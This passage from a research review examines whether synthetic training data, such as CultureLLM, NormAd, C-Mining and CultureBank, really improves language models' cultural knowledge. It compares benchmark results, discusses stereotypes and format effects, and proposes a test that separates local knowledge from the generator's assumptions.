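Only the base Llama, which had not previously been trained to follow instructions, improved. The researchers conclude that the survey data made the models better at following instructions but not necessarily at understanding cultural values. Better formatting could explain much of the base model's gain.

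The instruction-tuned models' results are harder to explain this way. These models gave far fewer invalid answers after training, which should have raised their scores, but their scores fell, probably because their valid answers had become less accurate. For Llama, more than half of the loss came from the Spanish tests, where F1 fell from 39.14 to 25.85.

Another result suggests that the specific answers mattered little. When the researchers trained the instruction-tuned Llama on all ten cultures together, its average F1 was 34.57, well above both the untrained model and the versions trained on separate cultures. In Li and colleagues' original experiments, by contrast, the separate CultureLLM models did better than the joint one. More training examples are a simpler explanation for the Llama result than a better grasp of ten cultures at once.

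The survey data also changed scores that have nothing to do with culture. The base Llama scored 35.05 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, before training. The version trained on Bangladeshi answers scored 48.67, and the one trained on American answers scored 23.00. Both learned from the same 50 survey questions, none of them about biology or mathematics. One possible cause is that the models learned to prefer the option numbers that were more common in their training data. The changes in MMLU scores were several times larger than the changes in the average cultural scores.

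The style of the training text may matter too. *Beyond Training for Cultural Awareness* compares subsets of Arabic, Chinese and Japanese training data and finds that features such as vocabulary richness are associated with cultural scores, in ways that differ between models. Two datasets can therefore lead to different scores even if they are equally accurate.

### Stories about etiquette

Adilazuarda and colleagues thought that survey answers might be too abstract to affect behaviour, so they added stories from NormAd, a collection of short scenes about etiquette. The instruction-tuned Llama's scores improved, with C-DIST rising from 0.76 to 0.89 and average F1 rising by more than 11 points to 40.94.

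Much of the rise in C-DIST came from the versions' scores becoming more alike. Versions trained on the wrong culture also came closer to the best score, from 0.72 to about 0.81 on average, so the advantage of training on the right culture grew only from about 0.04 to 0.08. Only one version was the best on its own culture, down from two.

The other models benefited less:

| Training data | Llama, C-DIST | Gemma, C-DIST | Qwen, C-DIST |
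|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| NormAd | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Survey and NormAd | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Survey, Wikipedia and NormAd | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

Adding Wikipedia slightly lowered C-DIST for Gemma and Qwen, and adding both Wikipedia and NormAd gave these two models their lowest scores. The researchers nevertheless write that adding these sources consistently improves C-DIST. With the survey and NormAd, average F1 rose by less than one point for Gemma and fell slightly for Qwen. Only Llama, the weakest of the three at the start, gained much.

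*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) is itself partly synthetic. It took etiquette norms for 75 countries from the Cultural Atlas, which draws on community interviews and expert review. GPT-4 Turbo then turned the norms into stories, each with a rule of thumb and an abstract value. In one story for Egypt, Michael finishes all his food to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The rule is to leave a little food as a sign of abundance, so the correct answer to whether he behaved acceptably is "no". GPT-4 checked the stories over three rounds and had the inconsistent ones rewritten. After some final checks, 2,633 stories remained.

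Workers checked a sample of 300 stories and approved 84.2% on average. They came from the United States, Mexico and India, so most of them could confirm only that a story matched the norm from the Cultural Atlas. They couldn't tell whether people still follow that norm, for example whether Egyptians still leave food on their plates.

Some of the answers counted as correct are also debatable. For each country, a third of the planned stories are "neutral", and GPT-4 Turbo based them on a norm from a different cultural region. In one neutral story for Mexico, Alex shares lunch with a friend who arrives unexpectedly, and a Mexican who called this acceptable would be marked wrong.

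NormAd therefore combines outside information with a model's elaboration, as CulturePark does. The experiment with Llama doesn't show which part helped. Training one version of Llama on the Cultural Atlas norms and another on the stories alone would separate the two effects.

### Four datasets and one base model

Most methods for making cultural data have been tested on different models, so their results are hard to compare. Zeng and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen2.5 7B, on data from several methods, including their own. Their method, C-Mining, finds seeds in Wikipedia articles and uses a larger Qwen model to write questions and answers about them.

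| Test | No extra training | CultureLLM | CultureSPA | CultureBank (social media posts) | C-Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalBench-Hard | 34.75 | 38.99 | 30.18 | 40.13 | 40.78 |
| CultureScope | 80.64 | 77.75 | 82.23 | 82.56 | 82.65 |
| SAGE | 93.19 | 90.02 | 92.46 | 96.23 | 96.59 |
| BLEnD | 77.12 | 74.75 | 78.69 | 77.75 | 80.94 |

CultureLLM's data raised the score on CulturalBench-Hard by 4.24 points but lowered scores on the other three benchmarks by two to three points. CultureSPA's data lowered the CulturalBench-Hard score by 4.57 points and the SAGE score slightly, but raised the other two. A researcher who used only CulturalBench-Hard would conclude that CultureLLM works and CultureSPA does harm, while one who used only BLEnD would conclude the opposite.

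The results on CulturalBench-Hard fit the idea that outside information matters, because CultureLLM's answers come from people and CultureSPA's come from the model. The test's true-or-false format could also explain the results. Guessing would get half the answers right if each question were scored separately, so scores near 35 imply a stricter rule, such as counting an item only if the model judges several options correctly. Under such a rule, a model that answers "true" slightly too often loses many points even if its knowledge is unchanged.

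Zeng and colleagues were promoting their own method, C-Mining, which came first on all four tests. Its lead over CultureBank was small on three of them. On CulturalBench-Hard, it led by 0.65 points, or about eight of the 1,228 questions. C-Mining also had 50,000 training examples, whereas CultureLLM's method normally makes 550 per culture. C-Mining's examples include true-or-false questions like those in CulturalBench-Hard.

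CultureBank's good result is notable because the researchers had no reason to favour it. CultureBank did worse than CulturePark's data in the CulturePark paper, but it beat CultureLLM on all four tests in the paper by Zeng and colleagues. Zeng and colleagues didn't include CulturePark, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they show how much a dataset's ranking can depend on the choice of test.

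### Who wrote the questions?

Two of the four tests rely heavily on models. For *CultureScope*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched professional cultural websites and Google for information on 140 aspects of Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures. GPT-4o summarised the pages, which included government sites and tourism portals, and a model wrote questions from the summaries. A model also grades the open answers, marking an answer wrong if it conflicts with the reference answer, so a vague reply might pass.

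Two annotators per culture approved over 99% of a sample of CultureScope's questions. They mainly checked that the question, the answer and the source text were consistent with each other. If a tourism portal described a custom that few people in Madrid still follow, a question about that custom would pass this check.

The other is SAGE, which Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2025) present in *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?*. Four experts selected 210 concepts, some of which a model had suggested. A largely rule-based process then expanded these into 4,530 questions in Chinese and Spanish. Human reviewers checked the questions in three rounds, so people had more control over SAGE than over CultureScope.

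SAGE's scores are hard to interpret, however. Guo and colleagues report an average of 0.11 out of 1 for Qwen2.5 14B in Chinese and 0.41 for GPT-4o. Zeng and colleagues report 93.19 out of 100 for Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller model from the same family. The two groups can't have scored the test in the same way. Guo and colleagues count a missing answer as wrong, and some models they tested scored below chance, so formatting may also have affected their results. C-Mining shares three authors with *CultureScope* and three with the SAGE paper.

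People had a larger part in making the other two tests. *CulturalBench* (2024) reports that people wrote its 1,696 questions with help from models, and that five human annotators verified each one. BLEnD, which covers everyday life in 16 cultures, also combines human and model work, but the same paper lists none of BLEnD's questions as verified this way.

A control experiment by Zeng and colleagues shows why authorship matters. They trained a larger model, Qwen3 32B, on data made from random Wikipedia entries instead of cultural seeds. The table shows the change from the untrained model:

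| Test | Random seeds | C-Mining's seeds |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE | +1.83 | +2.56 |
| CultureScope | +1.15 | +2.31 |
| CulturalBench-Hard | −1.31 | +2.36 |
| BLEnD | −1.50 | +3.18 |

Random seeds produced about 70% of C-Mining's gain on SAGE and half of its gain on CultureScope, but they lowered the scores on the two tests with more human input. The sceptical hypothesis predicts this pattern. Practice with question formats could also explain it, since C-Mining's examples, SAGE and CultureScope all mix multiple-choice, true-or-false and short-answer questions. Either way, a gain of one or two points on SAGE or CultureScope is weak evidence of cultural knowledge. C-Mining's seeds raised the scores on all four tests, which is stronger evidence.

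The model that generates the test data can even be one of the models tested. Rao and colleagues used NormAd to compare models including GPT-4, and acknowledge that GPT-4 may have had an unfair advantage because it helped to make the data. GPT-4 still scored only 87.6% when it was given the relevant rule of thumb, against 95.6% for people, so any advantage was far from decisive. But when the question gave only the country, GPT-4 was among the best models, and it could have been helped by an assumption that also appeared in the stories it wrote.

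### Answers that change with the format

Surveys avoid the problem of model-written questions because real people supply the answers. But they are a weaker test when a method also trains on them. CultureSPA, for example, imitated the World Values Survey's questions in training and then used the survey itself as the test. Practice at answering survey questions may not change how a model writes a story or advises a user about a funeral.

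Survey scores can also depend on trivial details of format. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 opinion questions to five leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data. A change of format could therefore shift a model's answers more than people's answers typically differ between countries.

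In another experiment, researchers asked GPT-4o whether it would rather save lives in one country or another. Without a neutral option, it appeared to value some nationalities above others. With a neutral option, it chose "no preference" every time. A paper that reported only one version would give a misleading picture of the model.

Khan and colleagues also prompted models to answer as people from a particular country. With an existing prompt, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from one another. With an automatically optimised prompt, the ratio was 1.94. Part of this distance probably comes from comparing a model's single choices with national averages, since most individual Jordanians would also be far from the Jordanian average. Still, the difference between the two prompts shows how much a result can depend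 on wording.

A good result on one topic may not carry over to others. A model that has learned Korean views on elections, for example, may have learned nothing about Korean views on hierarchy. When the researchers grouped 65 countries by only one or two of Hofstede's six dimensions, the groups matched those from all six little better than chance. This was true of both real national data and the models' answers.

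These experiments used prompts, not fine-tuning, and the researchers don't claim that survey-based tests are worthless. Fine-tuning on hundreds of multiple-choice answers might make a model's replies more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. A gain of about one point, such as CultureSPA's, needs to persist when the options appear in a different order.

A model can also appear to represent a country well without having learned anything about it. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that models gave similar answers for all countries, close to the middle of the scale on nearly every dimension, so their answers resemble those of any country whose average is also near the middle. The paper therefore proposes a measure that accounts for how far a model's answers for a country differ from the model's global average.

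### A test that could separate the two hypotheses

A model's score can rise even on a test written by local people when the model has only learned to copy the generator, the model that wrote its training data. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions about Jordan, and the generator gives the same answer as most Jordanians on 70 of them. Before training, a second model agrees with most Jordanians on 50 of those 70 questions and on 15 of the other 30. If training makes it copy the generator exactly, its score rises from 65 to 70, but it no longer agrees with most Jordanians on any of the other 30.

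| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Score if the generator's answers count as correct | 65 | 100 |
| Score if Jordanians' answers count as correct | 65 | 70 |
| Jordanian answers to the 30 disputed questions | 15 | 0 |

The trained model's score against Jordanians' own answers rises by five points, even though it now repeats all of the generator's mistakes. The harm is visible only in the disputed questions.

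A better test would therefore concentrate on them. Before making any training data, researchers would collect answers from people in the culture and from the generator, using the same prompt that will later produce the data. Let $D$ be the set of questions on which the two differ, $a(q)$ the local answer to question $q$, $g(q)$ the generator's answer and $f(q)$ the trained model's. Two shares then summarise the result:

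$$L = \frac{|\{q \in D : f(q) = a(q)\}|}{|D|}, \qquad G = \frac{|\{q \in D : f(q) = g(q)\}|}{|D|}$$

$L$ should rise if training adds or brings out real knowledge, and $G$ should rise if it passes on the generator's assumptions. With more than two options, both can fall, which would mean the model has replaced one mistake with another.

The researchers would train several copies of the same model on datasets with identical questions but different answers: the country's survey answers, the generator's answers, another country's answers, and the survey answers in scrambled order. Using the same questions keeps the amount and style of the text nearly constant. The last two datasets are the controls that the CultureLLM experiments lacked, and would show how much of any rise in $L$ comes from practice with the format. The test should also include topics that the training data don't cover, to help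 distinguish latent knowledge from newly learned answers.

Each copy should answer every question in several formats. The test should also include open questions, with people from the culture rating the answers. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their plans in advance, which would stop them from choosing the format with the best results afterwards. They also recommend red-teaming, in which people look for cases where a favourable result does not hold.

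Such a test needs many questions. If $L$ is about 40% and there are 300 disputed questions, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{300}} \approx 0.028,$$

or nearly three percentage points. Many of the gains reported for synthetic cultural data are smaller than that. At the rate of disagreement in the example, 300 disputed questions would require 1,000 questions about a single country.

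People can find disputed questions faster if they look for them. In *CulturalTeaming* (2024), 45 people attended one-hour sessions where an AI system helped them write questions that language models would get wrong. After careful review, the researchers kept 252 questions on 34 cultures, only about seven per culture, but more sessions on one country could produce enough.

However, choosing questions because the generator got them wrong makes training look more effective than it is. Some of those mistakes will have been due to chance, so even a copy trained on useless data would get some of the questions right. The copy trained on scrambled answers shows how large this effect is, and only a gain beyond it would count as evidence that the model has learned something about Jordan.

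## Which outside information breaks the circle?

The evidence is strongest for answers that people from a culture write themselves. Written sources such as Wikipedia also help, but mostly with subjects that people write about at length. In nearly every method, a model still rewrites the material and can reintroduce stereotypes even when the source is good.

### Concepts that stay in one language

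C-Mining, a method Zeng and colleagues developed at Huawei, takes its seeds from Wikipedia by looking for subjects that people write about mainly in one language. An encoder, a model that turns text into embeddings, places articles about mathematics near one another whether they are in German or Japanese. But articles connected with *jianghu* form their own group, because other languages have no close equivalent.

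The method first filters each language separately. It discards entries such as dates and units of measurement, and keeps articles that lie close to similar ones and whose paragraphs belong together. It then pools the languages and sorts the articles into clusters. A cluster $G$ supplies seeds if it has at least five articles and one language $l$ dominates it:

$$\gamma(G,l) = \frac{\text{number of articles in } G \text{ written in } l}{\text{number of articles in } G} > 0.8$$

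Suppose the cluster around *jianghu* has 20 articles, 17 of them in Chinese. The Chinese share is 0.85, so C-Mining keeps the cluster. If a cluster about mathematics has four articles in each of five languages, each language's share is 0.2 and C-Mining drops the cluster. Zeng and colleagues tried four thresholds, and models trained with a threshold of 0.8 did best. A threshold of 0.4 let in so many loosely related concepts that the smaller of their two models did worse than before training.

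The rule measures language, which is only a rough guide to culture. A cluster of articles about German railway stations could pass it. The rule would miss a custom that differs between Mexico and Spain, because people in both countries write in Spanish. If the encoder handles a language badly, ordinary concepts in that language may look isolated.

Professional translators rated the seeds for English, German, Japanese, Chinese, French and Spanish, and found them more culturally specific than those in an earlier collection, CultureAtlas. All six languages have large Wikipedias, so the ratings don't show how well the method would work for Igbo or Sundanese.

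### What the choice of seeds changed

A large Qwen model then sees the central terms of each cluster and writes the training data, 50,000 questions and instructions with their answers. Zeng and colleagues' comparison of random and mined seeds on Qwen3 32B also included seeds that had passed only the first filter. The table shows the results on the two tests in which people had the larger part:

| Seeds | CulturalBench-Hard | BLEnD |
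|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 44.62 | 82.63 |
| Random Wikipedia entries | 43.31 | 81.13 |
| Filtered within each language only | 44.83 | 83.38 |
| Filtered across languages as well | 46.98 | 85.81 |

The random seeds also came from Wikipedia, so a human source alone was not enough. Most of the gain came from comparing languages. On CulturalBench-Hard, the gain is about 29 of 1,228 questions, but it is slightly larger on BLEnD, which has over 50,000 questions.

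This is good evidence that a generator does better when it doesn't choose the topics, but weaker evidence that the trained model learned new facts. Qwen has almost certainly trained on Wikipedia before, and Zeng and colleagues write that the seeds activate "dormant cultural knowledge". C-Mining can fill a gap only where an article contains something the models had not retained.

C-Mining's main advantage is its low cost. Zeng and colleagues estimate that finding the seeds in a million entries costs about $11 with C-Mining, $1,750 with GPT-4o and over $50,000 by hand. These figures leave out the cost of writing and checking the training examples. The manual estimate also assumes that someone reads all million entries at five cents each. A person from the culture could name many of its customs without reading any entries, so the comparison exaggerates the cost of asking people.

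### Methods that look things up

Other methods search for documents and have a model write from them. *CultureSynth* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Wikipedia, in English and the local language. *CulFiT* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) starts from three existing collections of cultural statements. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CultureManager, which searches Google for documents relevant to a particular task.

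| Method | What it retrieves | Who checks the generated data | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CultureSynth | Wikipedia pages | Two native speakers per language, on samples of 120 questions | None, because it is a test |
| CulFiT | Statements already mined from the web, Wikipedia and social media | The generator | 4.0 and 6.6 points on CulturalBench, for two models |
| CultureManager | Google results, summarised by GPT-4o | Nobody | 3 to 26 points of F1, depending on the culture |

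In CultureSynth, GPT-4 proposes more than 1,000 keywords per language, which the method then looks up on Wikipedia. A Wikipedia page can correct what a model would have written about a keyword. But if GPT-4 doesn't propose a custom, the method never looks it up, so Wikipedia can't fill the gap. Native speakers considered 95% of the sampled Spanish questions culturally relevant, but only 71% of the Arabic and 67% of the Korean ones. Using Wikipedia as the standard, they rated almost 99% of the answers as good.

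CulFiT concentrates on what the trained model gets wrong. The generator writes a question and a reference answer, and the model to be trained answers the same question. The generator splits both answers into single claims and marks each reference claim as matched, missing or contradicted. Separating missing from contradicted claims is useful because a missing claim may point to a gap and a contradicted one to a stereotype or another error. The generator then writes a critique and translates the material into other languages.

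Llama 3.1 8B's BLEnD score rose from 12 to 20 for West Java and from 8 to 12 for Ethiopia, but only from 20.4 to 21.0 for Nigeria, and it fell slightly for South Korea. GPT-4o, without this training, scored 56 for West Java and 40 for Nigeria, so the smaller model still lacked much that a larger one had. Feng and colleagues also report a gain of 8.8 points on CANDLE500, but some of the training statements also came from the CANDLE collection.

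An answer can be consistent with its source and still be false. Feng and colleagues built a test with the same method, and one of its reference answers mentions the "Palestinian jihadist group Unified Leadership". But the Unified National Leadership was a coalition of mostly secular Palestinian factions that led the uprising of the late 1980s. A check that only compares the answer with its source might miss this mistake, whether it came from the source or the generator.

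CultureManager fits its data to the test most closely. GPT-4o reads some unlabelled examples of a task, such as posts to screen for hate speech, and writes search queries. It then uses the search results to write about 1,000 labelled examples per culture in the format of the task. In all five cultures, Llama 3.1 8B scored higher on average with these data than with CultureLLM's. The gain was largest for Chinese, and almost half of that gain came from spam detection. On Spanish stereotype detection, however, CultureManager scored 51 and CultureLLM 58.

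One of its published training examples asks how important rules are in German corporate culture. The answer is that people follow them strictly, which GPT-4o labels "True". This is one of the best-known stereotypes about Germans, yet training on such data raised Qwen2.5 7B's score on CulturalBench-Hard's German questions from 30 to 63. CultureLLM's data, made without web search, raised it to 59, so the retrieved pages can explain little of the gain. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left out human checks to keep the method fast and cheap.

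### Posts from social media

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *CultureBank* that formal sources such as Wikipedia miss much of what local communities experience. They collected 720,000 English comments from TikTok and later processed 528,000 from Reddit. Models extracted statements about who does what in which setting, grouped similar statements and wrote a summary of each group. CultureBank has about 23,000 of these summaries.

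Each summary comes with an agreement level, the share of comments in the group that agree with it. In one entry, some people in South Africa are frustrated at having to work out prices and taxes separately, while others are not. Recording such disagreement protects against stereotypes, and most synthetic datasets don't do it. However, the agreement level describes the people who commented, who may differ from the population.

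They are probably an unusual group. The TikTok comments came from posts with the hashtags "#culturaldifference" and "#cultureshock", which people use for things that surprised them. Visitors and migrants write many such posts, and a habit that surprises nobody is unlikely to appear. Shi and colleagues also dropped groups of fewer than five comments, which removes rare customs along with noise. C-Mining's minimum of five articles has the same drawback.

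Annotators checked 200 entries and found about 85% meaningful and over 93% traceable, meaning that related information exists online. A popular stereotype is also easy to trace, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that stereotypes may remain in the data.

The gains from training were small. Mixtral improved from 79.5 to 81.8 on GlobalOpinionQA. On CultureNLI, a test based on the judgments of Americans and Indians, it gained 1.6 points for the United States and 0.5 for India. After a further round of training, it fell below its starting score for both countries.

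### What everyone knows but few people write down

Social norms are a particular problem for any method that relies on written sources. In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture and recorded how many of the questions native speakers could answer without looking anything up. They also searched Google for each question and had GPT-4o score the best of the top ten pages from 1 to 10.

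| Kind of question | Chinese: known to native speakers | Chinese: best page | Arabic: known to native speakers | Arabic: best page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foods, people, places and other entities | 50% | 5.63 | 70% | 5.87 |
| Language, proverbs and slang | 56% | 6.53 | 20% | 7.19 |
| Social norms | 96% | 2.69 | 100% | 2.31 |
| Everyday common sense | 100% | 2.90 | 90% | 2.96 |

The web pages were most useful for the topics people knew least about. Few people explain online what all their neighbours already do, but they have a reason to explain an obscure proverb. For Japanese, the pages scored poorly on every kind of question. All these scores are somewhat low because a page rarely answers a question directly, but this is true for both proverbs and norms.

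*CultureSynth* and similar methods should therefore work better for proverbs than for table manners. *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (2026) likewise warns that "offline" cultural knowledge is missing from web-scale datasets and recommends working directly with communities.

A model can have learned a norm that a search doesn't find. GPT-4o scored 8.72 on the Chinese norms without any search. Models have probably learned many Chinese norms from stories and conversations in which nobody states them outright. For a community with few such texts, neither the model nor the search engine is likely to help.

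### Native speakers as judges

Guo and colleagues used native speakers mainly to rate what models had written. Nine models answered each question, and the raters scored the answers from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained smaller models to prefer the highest-rated answer to the lowest-rated one. With this method, people decide which answer is right for their culture, although models still write most of the text.

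Average scores rose for all four small models that Guo and colleagues trained. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 3.78 to 4.88 on Chinese culture, while Mistral 7B improved only from 3.53 to 3.61. The researchers conclude that a model needs some basic knowledge of a culture before preferences can help it.

Their detailed results support this. Scores fell in nine of the 60 combinations of model, culture and question type, and six of those drops concerned entities or language. Mistral got better at Chinese norms but worse at Chinese entities. Raters can reject a stereotype, but their rankings can't add a fact that none of the nine models wrote.

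Human ratings weren't always necessary. Guo and colleagues also tried MAPO, which takes the preferences from a model's own signals. With MAPO, Llama did slightly better than with human ratings on Arab and Japanese culture and slightly worse on Chinese culture. Gemma 2 9B did better with human ratings on all three. Much of the benefit for Llama may therefore have come from knowledge already in the model.

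Only two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese native speakers did the main rating, and students living abroad wrote the new questions about norms and common sense. The students looked for ideas in posts about "culture shock", so their questions may be skewed toward the surprising, as CultureBank is. A second group of raters largely agreed with the first, but two or three people can't show how opinions differ across the Arab world. A survey is still the better way to correct a stereotype that exaggerates how common an opinion is.

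Guo and colleagues argue that questions written by people avoid some of the inaccuracy and overgeneralisation they saw in existing datasets. Their example is the statement "In China, it is common to drink soup after the main dish".

### Native speakers as authors

*Culture Cartography* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for finding cultural knowledge that a model lacks. GPT-3.5 generates questions about a culture and several answers to each. It then estimates the probability that each answer is correct, and the tool highlights answers with a probability of 0.4 or below. People from the culture can correct the answers, add their own or change the question. The model bases its next suggestions on these edits.

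In the paper's example, the model generates a question about Christmas gifts in Indonesia. A Muslim woman from Java changes the occasion to Idul Fitri, the festival at the end of Ramadan. The new question leads to *salam tempel*, the custom of giving children newly printed banknotes in envelopes.

The edits matter because a model's uncertainty reveals only some of its gaps. It can point to a doubtful answer to a question the model wrote, but not to a custom the model never mentions or a stereotype it states with confidence. The tool relies on people to catch those, and its instructions remind them that they know their culture better than the AI does.

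Nineteen Indonesians and nine Nigerians took part. Ziems and colleagues compared the answers they wrote with answers from GPT-3.5 that they had approved. Several newer models had up to 100 tries to list each answer, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Source of the answers | DeepSeek R1, Indonesia | DeepSeek R1, Nigeria | GPT-4o, Indonesia | GPT-4o, Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, approved by local people | 100% | 98% | 87% | 86% |
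| Local people, answering fixed questions | 91% | 92% | 75% | 83% |
| Local people, free to change the questions | 85% | 82% | 66% | 70% |

DeepSeek R1, a strong Chinese model from early 2025, could list nearly everything that GPT-3.5 had written. GPT-3.5's answers were mostly accurate, but they could have taught R1 almost nothing. Local people supplied considerably more that was new to R1, especially when they chose the questions. For example, R1 missed *baseprah*, a meal in Borneo that people of different social status eat together.

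R1 still found more than four fifths of the local answers, and today's models would probably find more. But the test is generous, because a model that first produces a custom on its ninetieth try is unlikely to mention it in an ordinary conversation.

Web search didn't fill the gaps. GPT-4o's share fell with search, from 66% to 62% for Indonesia and from 70% to 55% for Nigeria. Ziems and colleagues suspect that search directs a model towards the best-known facts. By contrast, GPT-4o with search scored 91% on BLEnD's questions about Indonesia.

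This method has its own biases. All participants came from Upwork, a freelancing website, and had to know English, so they were probably better educated than average. Nine people can't represent a country with over 500 languages. The participants also saw the model's suggestions as they worked, which may have drawn some of them towards familiar topics.

### Small human datasets and large generated ones

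Ziems and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the free answers and on local people's preferences between answers. The set has only 1,107 answers written from scratch. Llama's BLEnD score rose 6.5 points for Nigeria, to 62.5, and 7.1 points for Indonesia, to 73.6. CulFiT's training started with about 45,000 generated examples covering more than 100 countries, and Llama gained 0.6 points for Nigeria and 6.1 for Indonesia. The two papers scored BLEnD differently, so the comparison is rough, but the gains from the small human set were at least comparable.

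The paper's headline gain of 19.2 points amounts to only five more correct answers from Llama on 26 CulturalBench questions about Indonesia. Qwen2 7B, which started with more knowledge, showed no significant gain on either test. Ziems and colleagues also didn't train a model on the approved GPT-3.5 answers alone, which would have been the most direct test of whether human authorship made the difference.

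In CARE, Guo and colleagues trained models for Japanese on either their own 757 questions with human ratings or 12,900 translated examples from a general synthetic dataset. Llama's score rose from 2.63 to 3.11 with the human ratings and fell to 2.55 with the synthetic data. But the synthetic examples weren't about culture, so the difference may be due to their subject as well as their origin. For Arabic, Llama did equally well with CARE and with another synthetic dataset about three times its size.

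### Local language without local people

Data can be in the right language without containing any outside information. In *Cultural (In)Competence*, Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on general instructions in English, Dutch and Chinese, then tested whether the models could tell which stereotypes people recognise in the United States, the Netherlands and China. Every statement in the test is a stereotype somewhere, but the models too often answered that people in the given country would recognise it.

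Training in the local language usually helped. Qwen3 8B's F1 score for the Netherlands rose from 0.208 to 0.310 after training on one Dutch dataset. But GPT-4 had recreated that dataset from an English original, GPT-3.5 had translated another, and ChatGPT had written the answers in the Chinese data. None of these datasets was about stereotypes, and one consisted of programming questions.

It is hard to see how such data could teach a model what Dutch people believe. Adding more data didn't steadily improve the results either. Llama scored 0.371 for the Netherlands before training, 0.355 after 10,000 Dutch examples, 0.391 after 200,000 and 0.381 after 400,000. For the United States, 10,000 English examples raised its score from 0.272 to 0.383.

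Spliethöver and colleagues suggest that the training may have partly undone earlier safety training, which can make models treat all offensive statements with the same caution. If so, the models became better at detecting stereotypes without learning anything about the three countries.

Prompting a model in the local language doesn't solve the problem. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) reports that networks of cultural knowledge drawn from a model were better in English than in the local language, even for Chinese, Indonesian and Arab culture. The networks still helped smaller models by giving them knowledge from the larger one.

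### When a model rewrites a good source

A generator can also remove the detail from accurate material. The paper on CultureBank opens with a sentence credited to the dataset: "Globally, people express pride, celebrate, and respect cultural diversity". Almost nothing specific is left of what people originally wrote on TikTok or Reddit. A summary of many comments tends to keep what they share and omit the detail that made one of them informative.

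C-Mining's sample output is more specific, but still familiar. When asked about New Year in China and the United States, the trained model mentions cleaning the house to sweep away bad luck and the Spring Festival Gala on television. The untrained model mentioned neither. Both are standard in introductions to Chinese New Year, not the subtle local material that Zeng and colleagues hoped to find. The trained model also lists the Rose Parade and the Tournament of Roses as separate American events, although the parade is part of the Tournament.

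Developers can avoid the rewriting by training on the original text. Guo and colleagues tested Swallow, a family of existing models that other researchers had trained further on a large body of Japanese text. The Swallow version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 5.69 on Japanese culture, against 2.63 for the original. The score for entities rose from 2.20 to 5.63, and the score for language and proverbs rose from 1.97 to 4.63. Training the original Llama on human preferences had added only about half a point overall.

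Swallow's training also included Japanese instructions, so the text may not account for the whole gain. Still, the gain is much larger than any that preferences produced in the same study, and it includes the kind of facts that preferences often failed to add. Combining the two scored highest, at 6.01.

This remedy depends on a large supply of text, which Japanese has and Sundanese does not. For a community that writes little online, a developer has to collect the missing knowledge from people and should keep their wording wherever possible.
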